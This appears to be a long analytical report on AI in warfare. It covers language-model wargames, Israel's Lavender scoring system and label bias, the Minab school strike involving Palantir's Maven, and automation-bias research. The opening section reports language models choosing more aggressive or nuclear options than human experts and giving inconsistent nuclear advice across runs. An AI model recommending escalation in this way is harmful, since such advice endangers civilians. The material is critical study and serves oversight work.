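In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to national-security experts and to language models. The players advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China, first setting the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon and then choosing a further response. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered their choices. The models also failed to reflect how differently people with different backgrounds would act. The models tested are now old. The experts came mostly from the US security community, so the experiment compares the models with one professional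 culture and does not test whether the models' decisions were correct.

More recent models look less aggressive in another comparison, though the people in it were students. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings and options that groups of MBA students had used in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54% of cases in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so guessing would match the students roughly 17 to 33% of the time, about the same as the models' rate in the second round.

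Two groups of students might disagree just as much, so low agreement does not mean the models gave bad advice. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, and the models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, cooperation and reducing risk. This qualifies Payne's results, because models that readily use nuclear weapons in a contest between two fictional rivals can sound cautious and diplomatic in a classroom exercise.

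### What a game can predict about advice

Sceptics object that simulations without real stakes are weak evidence of how models would advise in real use, and that a model told to play a ruthless leader may just be playing the part well. The simulations also force models to make choices that a real adviser would avoid. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their nuclear questions, the models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14, the models proposed conditional cooperation, which was not among the original options.

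The objection is a strong reason not to read the percentages as forecasts. A staff officer would not normally ask a model to play the president of a fictional superpower, and the officer's system would have its own instructions, documents and software tools. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". But artificiality weakens reassuring results as much as alarming ones, so a model's restraint in a game does not show that its advice would be restrained in practice.

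Matlin (2026) sensibly argues in *Position* that wargames can expose a model's failures, but that passing one does not show the model is safe to inform real plans. On this view, the civilian strikes Drinkall reports are a reason to check a planning tool for unlawful suggestions, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it will make them.

Models can also give inconsistent advice, a weakness that does not depend on how realistic the game is. Jensen and colleagues put every question in the 2026 benchmark to each model five times, changing only the order of the options. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed for just 43% of questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would have no sign that the next answer might be different.

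## Lavender and the law of war on biased targeting

Whether someone belongs to an armed group is a matter of fact, but an army often doesn't know the answer. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israel's military had used a machine-learning system, Lavender, to estimate it for most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking before they approved bombings based on its scores. The military denies this and says Lavender is only a database.

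One of Abraham's sources also said the training examples included civilians. If so, Lavender had an inherited flaw that the army's accuracy check could easily have missed.

### What the officers described

Abraham (2024) based *‘Lavender’*, an article in +972 Magazine archived by the AI Incident Database, on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The officers said Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

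In earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers built a case against each one. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, but it did not know who the junior members were. Lavender supplied the names, flagging about 37,000 people at its peak.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people and judged Lavender to be 90% accurate. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind them. One senior officer, "B.", spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that pace, one person working full time could check all 37,000 names in about five weeks, compared with more than 18 years at an hour per name.

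Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a flagged person entered the family home. The sources said the army at first allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that the limit later fell and rose again.

The officers' accounts of the timing are not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said that approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and that the army began tracking everyone on the list some weeks after that. Outsiders cannot resolve these differences because the officers are anonymous.

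### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), in a statement last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for treating someone as a target. A trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm. The IDF also denied to the Guardian that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. A Washington Post report reprinted in the NZ Herald quotes the military's view that its tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced civilian harm.

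The two sides disagree about what Lavender does and how officers used it. Some evidence about what it does comes from outside the six interviews. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool that rated people by their suspected links to militants. The officer said the military had first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The presentation is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it predicts who is a terrorist, unless the tool was no longer in use. But the officer also said that people made the final decisions, as the IDF maintains.

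The evidence about how the IDF used the tools is weaker. The IDF describes what its regulations require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems.

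Later work has added testimony and legal argument. In the documentary *NAZA*, which won a prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026, soldiers describe the army's methods. Abraham co-directed the film, so it is not an independent check on the article. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) discuss their legal study of Lavender, but their account of how the system works also draws on journalists' investigations.

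### How a loose definition gets into the scores

Label bias is systematic error in the answers a model learns from. An ordinary classifier needs examples of both militants and civilians, but an army has only a list of people it believes to be militants. According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in the presentation used positive-unlabelled learning, which compares the people on such a list with everyone else. The second group includes both civilians and militants the army has not yet found.

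Suppose the list is a random sample of all militants and contains a share *c* of them. For a person with characteristics *x*,

P(on the list | *x*) = *c* × P(militant | *x*)

A model trained to predict who is on the list then ranks people correctly by how likely they are to be militants. Now suppose the list also contains a share *d* of civil defence workers, who rescue people and fight fires. The model then learns

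P(on the list | *x*) = *c* × P(militant | *x*) + *d* × P(civil defence worker | *x*)

If *c* and *d* are equal, somebody who is certainly a civil defence worker scores as high as somebody who is certainly a militant.

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. The source warned that learning from these employees' communications would lead Lavender to flag more civilians. Other officers said it sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, as well as militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

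The features may have made this worse. A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. Its examples of suspicious behaviour include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. War forces civilians to change both, so features that identify militants in peacetime may flag displaced families during a war. According to B., the most common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed the new user.

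An accuracy check misses label bias if the checkers use the same loose definition as the trainers. The table shows an invented sample of 1,000 flagged people.

| Who they are | Number | Under the loose definition | Under the strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the armed wing | 720 | Correct | Correct |
| Police and civil defence workers | 180 | Correct | Wrong |
| People with no link to Hamas | 100 | Wrong | Wrong |
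| Error rate | | 10% | 28% |

Abraham describes the army's check as measuring affiliation with Hamas, but B. took the result to mean membership of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed many civilians, so the two standards could produce very different results.

### What 10% of 37,000 means

If 10% of the 37,000 people Lavender flagged were flagged wrongly, that is 3,700 people. Because Lavender scored almost the whole population, its false positive rate would then be only about 0.16%.

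The figure of 3,700 is reliable only if the sample represented the full list. If the staff checked 300 people, sampling error alone gives a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. The figure also depends on whether the checkers applied the right definition. With the invented 28% error rate, it would be 10,360.

The calculation also assumes that the score needed to flag someone did not change after the check. B. said officers lowered it on days when they ran short of targets. For example, a strict threshold might flag 20,000 people, of whom 1,000 (5%) are civilians, while a lower one flags 37,000, of whom 3,700 (10%) are civilians. The 17,000 people added would then include 2,700 civilians, or about 16%, so the 10% average would understate the risk that someone added on those days was a civilian.

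The figure of 3,700 is also not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the figure leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified militants. If the sources are right about the casualty limits, those limits would have permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant even if Lavender had never made a mistake.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that speed and scale did more harm than individual errors. The army said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Faster target selection probably contributed to the rise, but AI cannot account for all of it if, as Abraham's sources say, the army also widened its definition of a target and accepted more civilian deaths.

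### Three rules on attacks

No rule in the law of war mentions bias, but a biased system could still lead an army to break the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. SIPRI worked through hypothetical cases with 15 experts to find out how this could happen. These three rules are customary law, so they bind every party to a conflict.

Under the principle of distinction, an army may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. A system that mistakes civilians for fighters can lead to a breach. The risk is greatest when fighters wear no uniform, because the system must then rely on behaviour. It may classify men firing into the air at a celebration as an armed unit, or treat a person's failure to respond as hostile when the cause is a disability. A system that recognises surrender only by raised arms may miss other gestures, and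 training data contain few examples of surrender of any kind. Human Rights Watch adds that the law presumes people to be civilians, whereas a tool that scores a whole population treats everyone as a possible suspect.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The danger under this rule is that a system will overlook civilians. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to 30% during a conflict. In a district of 1,000 people, a system built on pre-war data could undercount people with disabilities by 140.

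The same risk arose in Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch, the Israeli military tracked the evacuation of northern Gaza through the locations of more than a million mobile phones. Israel had cut the power lines, and people who could not charge their phones could disappear from the data. Officers might then have concluded that an inhabited area was empty. A fixed limit of 15 or 20 deaths would also be a problem, because it would not vary with the importance of the target. The IDF says it assesses every strike individually.

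The rule of precaution requires an army to do everything feasible to verify its targets and to take constant care to spare civilians. SIPRI concludes that users breach this rule, rather than the rule of distinction, if they act on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or checking further. Negligence can be enough for a breach, even without intent to harm. A check that only confirms a target's sex cannot protect a civilian man. The duty of precaution arguably extends to a system's design, so careless selection of training data could also breach it.

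SIPRI also discusses a ban on adverse distinction, meaning unfavourable treatment based on race, religion, sex or similar criteria. The ban clearly protects prisoners, but states have not settled whether it applies to targeting.

### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. SIPRI recommends using these reviews to compare a system's training data with the place where the army will use it, and to test whether its errors affect some groups more than others.

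Such a review could have asked who counted as a "Hamas operative" in Lavender's training data. But Israel has not joined the protocol, and states disagree about whether the duty to review binds countries that haven't joined. An army could also argue that a database is not a means of warfare. Even a thorough review would have a limited effect if officers could later change the threshold without another review.

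### When a known bias makes use unlawful

Some experts consulted by SIPRI think that very general target profiles can hardly satisfy the rule of distinction, which requires a judgement about each person in context. Others say the law gives armies wide discretion to decide what marks someone as a target. SIPRI sees a limit to that discretion, since a criterion that is unreasonable and causes foreseeable, systematic errors may be unlawful in itself. In other cases, the army must take precautions against foreseeable bias. Woodcock and Rehak argue that using Lavender led to systematic violations of the law.

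If the reported 10% error rate is right, the errors were foreseeable, because the army had measured them before it approved the lists. That alone does not make every use of Lavender unlawful, because an analyst who investigates a high score can still discover that the person is a civilian. Whether its use was lawful therefore depends largely on how carefully people verified the targets, which is where the officers and the IDF disagree most.

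SIPRI makes different recommendations for decision-support systems and for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Most of its experts opposed using autonomous weapons in populated areas, and most wanted to restrict them to objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores. For decision-support systems, SIPRI calls for several layers of verification, with enough time to compare each recommendation with other sources.

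### The argument that people are biased too

B. trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, likewise argues that targeting by humans suffers from prejudice and error, citing racial profiling by US police. Bruun and Bo agree that biased human decisions have long had grave consequences in war, but warn that AI produces flawed recommendations faster and leaves less time to correct them.

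The argument is a good reason to compare Lavender with human analysts rather than with a perfect system. A fair comparison would need error rates for both, measured on the same people with the same strict definition, but neither the IDF nor Abraham's sources give an error rate for analysts. People also supplied Lavender's labels, so the system could inherit their prejudices and repeat one mistake throughout a list of 37,000 people, not just in the cases a single analyst handles.

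Neustein also defends Lavender as necessary, arguing that foreign governments pressed Israel to finish quickly while Hamas held hostages, and that without automation the army would have had to flatten whole areas. Time pressure matters legally because the law requires only feasible precautions. But the decision to pursue thousands of junior militants created much of the workload, and some of the pressure came from inside Israel. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account that, two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. Neustein's defence also assumes that Lavender turned intelligence into targets, which the IDF denies.

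### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

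Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Ireland, unsuccessfully proposed negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention has 128 member countries and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

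Ireland has also asked for future rules to include duties to address bias. Even binding rules on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender, because both Abraham's sources and the IDF say a person approved each target.

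## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A US intelligence database still listed the building as part of a naval base, although a fence had separated the two for about ten years.

As with Lavender, people approved the target with the help of software. The Lavender dispute is about a model's scores, whereas the error at Minab was in an old record that people had written and never corrected. The dispute over Minab is about whether officers expected software to catch that error.

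### The number of deaths

Estimates of the death toll differ. Iranian officials gave one figure to The New York Times (2026), and Iranian state media gave a higher one, which CNN's Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore repeat in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Later counts come from the Iranian newspaper Etemad Online (2026); Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm from air strikes; and Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

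| Source | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times | At least 175 | Most of them children |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen and colleagues | At least 182 | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Etemad Online, April | 156 | |
| Torpey, September | More than 150 | At least 123 children |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | Vast majority children; at least 95 wounded |

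Human Rights Watch (2026) compared lists of the dead with the names on body bags and caskets and immediately matched some of them. The Airwars figure is probably the most reliable, because it is recent, independent of both governments and close to the Iranian newspaper's total. The first Iranian figures may have been too high.

Accounts of the attack also vary. Amnesty International (2026) cites the provincial governor, who said the school was hit at 10.45 a.m., an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Etemad Online reports that the first missile landed at 11.20. Most accounts mention two missiles, but Just Security describes three impacts. After the first impact, the head teacher reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and telephoned parents to collect them, but the second hit the prayer room.

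### From naval base to school

The school shares a block with buildings of the naval branch of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and its site was once part of that branch's base. The New York Times used satellite images to trace how the site was separated from the base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built between the school and the base. The nearby watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

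Torpey reports that the new walls and entrances seem to have been finished by 2017, and that an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Officials told The New York Times that the building had not always been a school. It is unclear exactly when the school opened.

### The old record and the missing note

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, had coded the building as a military target. The agency's main database, MIDB, is decades old. According to OODA Loop, analysts update it by hand and struggle to keep up with the data from new sensors. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that MIDB's automated replacement is years behind schedule, and that in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

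The DIA had also paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy, so its records on the navy were more likely to be out of date when President Trump made the navy a leading target.

Bloomberg reported in June that one analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them as early as 2019, but in a tool with no connection to the database that planners used for targeting, so the note never reached the people who prepared the strike. The Decoder adds that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a connection. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. In a letter published by his office, Senator Tim Kaine complained that officials kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target, but the letter relies on press reports and does not confirm them independently.

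The Decoder says the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the playground was already there, so its age can't fully explain the mistake. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to notice the playground or compare the picture with an older one, and would have started from a record that described a naval building.

### What Maven Smart System does

Maven Smart System, built by the US software company Palantir, is much broader than Project Maven's image-recognition models and combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data in one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that military staff use the system to plan strikes by clicking and dragging. The system can suggest targets and help staff decide how to attack them, taking account of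 fuel and munitions. Work that once took hours or days now takes minutes.

Maven is a decision-support system, because people formally choose the targets. Livingstone put its object-recognition accuracy at roughly 60%, but that probably mattered little at Minab, since the building was a fixed site that intelligence staff had already identified.

Albergotti's sources said the compound would have come from a list that the US had compiled over decades. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it. According to Torpey's account of the Bloomberg investigation, staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven therefore seems to have recommended an existing entry rather than found a new one. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role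 in the War on Iran* instead describes the school as an addition to an "AI-generated target list". Both descriptions could fit a list that people wrote and software ranked, but they imply very different roles for the software.

### What Claude did

Maven also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. According to Albergotti, Claude scans and summarises documents. The New York Times reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

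The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That is hard to reconcile with the Times's description, unless those reports attributed the whole platform's output to Claude. None of these accounts shows that Claude processed the Minab record. Even if it did summarise documents about the site, it could not have mentioned the analyst's note without access to the tool that contained it.

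### Bypassed warnings and approval

Officers at CENTCOM used the DIA's data to produce the coordinates for the strike. When such data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's satellite images of potential targets. By March, investigators had not worked out why nobody had done so.

CNN later reported that the databases did contain warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed these warnings, then approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two sources said commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the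 alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

Target vetting, an optional step, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

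US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. At an hour per target, ten people would need 12.5 eight-hour days to check 1,000 targets, and one person would need 125.

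### What is established

Strong public evidence indicates that the United States hit the school. Satellite images and verified videos show a precision strike on the school at about the same time as attacks on the neighbouring base, and one video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Satellite images also show that the building had looked like a school for years. According to Airwars, the US government had not admitted causing civilian harm as of June, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

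Almost everything reported about what happened inside the US military comes from anonymous officials. The old DIA coding is the best supported claim, because The New York Times and CNN both attributed it to people briefed on the preliminary findings. The analyst's note, the bypassed warnings and the reliance on Maven each rest mainly on one news organisation's reporting, which several outlets repeated without adding new evidence.

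President Trump blamed Iran for the strike in early March. Lowell traced the claim to an early intelligence assessment that officials dismissed almost immediately (*Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*).

### Who or what was to blame

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which looked like a common human mistake in war. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add that information to the targeting database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can examine far more material than people can.

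By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review had told Bloomberg that poor intelligence and outdated images contributed to the strike, as did some CENTCOM staff's overreliance on Maven's AI. Some users expected the AI to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though the officials could not clearly explain why.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality.

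These accounts can be reconciled. People wrote the record and failed to correct it, as the March sources said. Other people may then not have checked for such errors because they trusted Maven to find them. CNN's report also fits if the commanders who saw the warnings were not the users who expected them from Maven, or if alerts in the database did not appear in Maven. Nobody has publicly confirmed either possibility.

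All the sources have interests to protect. Palantir sells Maven, and the Pentagon has made it central to its operations. Military officials might prefer to share the blame with a contractor. The criticism from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, is more persuasive because it does not favour the military. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that military targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

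Lawfare places responsibility higher up, arguing that the Pentagon had abandoned practices meant to prevent this kind of mistake. The staff cuts support that argument, though a larger team using the same database might still have missed the school.

### The Pentagon inquiry

Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted a report to CENTCOM in April.

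Military analysts usually assess a strike in three stages, the last of which examines all the relevant images and intelligence. They completed the first two within a week, and the results indicated that the US had hit the school. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had not ordered the third stage by early July and called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that CENTCOM had held the report because the failures went back years and needed more examination.

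The most recent news coverage, from mid-October, indicates a further delay. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been almost complete for months. Trump had already told Fox News in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

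Without the report, outsiders cannot tell which alerts appeared on which screens, or who dismissed them. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played, and by September the Pentagon had not answered publicly.

### The UN finding

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported (A/HRC/63/61) that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

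The rule of precaution includes a duty to verify targets. The mission found that the US had not taken every practical step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence". In its view, the US aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, and was reckless about that risk.

Because the finding rests on recklessness, the mission did not need to show that anyone knew the building was a school. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the US "does not target civilians", which denies only intent. If CNN's sources are right, the bypassed warnings would be strong evidence of awareness. A defence lawyer could answer that a general warning about old data reveals little about any one building. But the school was on Google Maps, so checking might have taken only a few minutes, which would weaken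 that answer.

### Whether this was a machine-learning failure

The Minab strike was probably not a machine-learning failure in the narrow sense. No public evidence shows that a model misidentified the building, and the record was wrong before Maven received it. Torpey describes an error that did come from a model, in which a special operations analyst's chatbot falsely reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran.

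The same kind of mistake occurred long before Maven. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA, using outdated maps, took the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

In the wider sense, though, Maven had an inherited flaw, because that sense includes weaknesses in data a system uses, even if it was not trained on that data. A platform that treats old records as current will recommend targets that no longer exist. The problem resembles concept drift, because the correct label for one building changed from "naval base" to "school" while the database kept the old label. A more accurate model would not have helped if it accepted that label without checking it.

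Maven could have made the flaw more dangerous in two ways. It sped up the work, which left less time for doubts to emerge, and its lack of warnings may have reassured users. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are wrong. If a system checks for contradictions and catches 80% of the errors, four wrong records remain among those it does not flag. If it makes no such check, all 20 remain, and the lack of a warning is no evidence that a record is correct. A user who mistakes the second kind of system for the first will underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

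Palantir may be right that its contract made the government responsible for the data, but the company still decided whether to build checks into Maven and how clearly to tell users what the software did not check. Nobody has published the training or documentation that CENTCOM's staff received, so it is hard to say how much of the misunderstanding was Palantir's fault.

### What an automatic check could have caught

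The simplest check compares dates and needs no machine learning. It would have flagged Minab if it measured the age of the evidence. A check that measured the time since the last review could have missed it, because each careless revalidation would have made the record look new. The alerts CNN describes suggest that some check of this kind worked and that commanders overrode it.

Comparing satellite images would have given more specific evidence. New walls, extra entrances and a playground were visible from space by 2018. According to Albergotti, the military already had software that could compare satellite images pixel by pixel, but reviewers normally requested it only after noticing something odd. Running it on every target would have meant that reviewers didn't have to notice something first, but it would also have flagged many harmless changes, such as a new roof on a building that was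 still military.

A search of public maps might have taken even less effort. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Maps can be wrong or incomplete, and an enemy could add a false school to a map to protect a base, so a flag should prompt a closer look rather than automatically remove the target.

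The table uses invented numbers to compare an age check with a map check on 1,000 targets, 20 of which are no longer military.

| Check | Targets flagged | Wrong targets found | Share of flags that are right | Time to recheck at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence more than five years old | 600 | 19 | 3% | 600 hours |
| School or hospital on a public map | 60 | 12 | 20% | 60 hours |

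The age check finds more of the errors, but 97% of its flags are false alarms, so reviewers may be tempted to dismiss them all quickly. The map check misses eight wrong targets but gives reviewers a specific reason to doubt each target it flags. Using the map check first would lead reviewers to places like Minab sooner. Linking the analysts' notes to the target database would have been more direct, because someone had already found the error at Minab.

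After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for errors found or false alarms. Such checks were therefore technically possible, but they won't help if commanders can dismiss the results as easily as they reportedly dismissed the earlier warnings.

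A stricter design would hold a flagged target until a named officer had checked a current image. In the invented example, ten people could check all 600 old records in seven and a half working days. That is far too slow once a war has begun, but CENTCOM had kept its list of Iranian targets for years and could have done most of the checking beforehand.

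## Experiments on how far officers and civilians trust AI advice

Armed forces and police usually leave the final decision to a person and assume they will catch the machine's mistakes. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, caught one in 1983, when he judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not alert his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, contrasts Petrov with the American analyst whose AI-assisted report of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese ship proved false. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, write that the report circulated across the US military in spring 2026 and the military began planning a response. Aircraft were in the air when somebody found the error.

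Experiments can measure how often people catch such errors, which neither case shows. In the first experiment on automation bias in a military group, cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for civilians of similar age and education. The reasons for the gap are unclear, and the task was much simpler than combat.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

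During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot follows rules that engineers wrote, so it is not a machine-learning system, but its crews had the same job as people who supervise one. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces that mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for defending against a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to misidentify. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper.

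The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. That would make sense in a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft also performed very poorly.

Patriot shot friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or once in every 20,500. But those two shootings were 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The rate was that high because Patriot had so few enemy missiles to shoot at.

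After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could check again before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

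People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Measuring reliance

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. To measure the two, researchers count mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Each can be expressed as a rate:

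over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = correct advice rejected / all correct advice

Both rates are needed, because someone who accepts all of the AI's advice has an under-reliance rate of zero, and someone who rejects all of it has an over-reliance rate of zero.

These rates describe final decisions, but not how much the advice influenced them. A person who would have made the same mistake alone also counts as accepting wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares people's answers before and after they see the advice, and counts only cases where the first answer and the advice differ.

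| First answer | AI advice | Person changes the answer | Person keeps the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | Correct | Under-reliance |

### When a human check lowers accuracy

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A person reviews the answers, keeps 95% of the right ones and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. The person fixes 30 errors but introduces 45, which lowers the number of right answers from 900 to 885, or from 90% to 88.5%.

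If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *k* the share of right answers the person keeps and *c* the share of wrong ones the person corrects, then

accuracy of the pair = *ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*

The person improves on the AI only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *a*(1 − *k*). The table holds *k* at 95% and *c* at 30% and varies only the AI's accuracy, *a*. The last column shows the share of the AI's errors the person would have to correct to match the AI alone.

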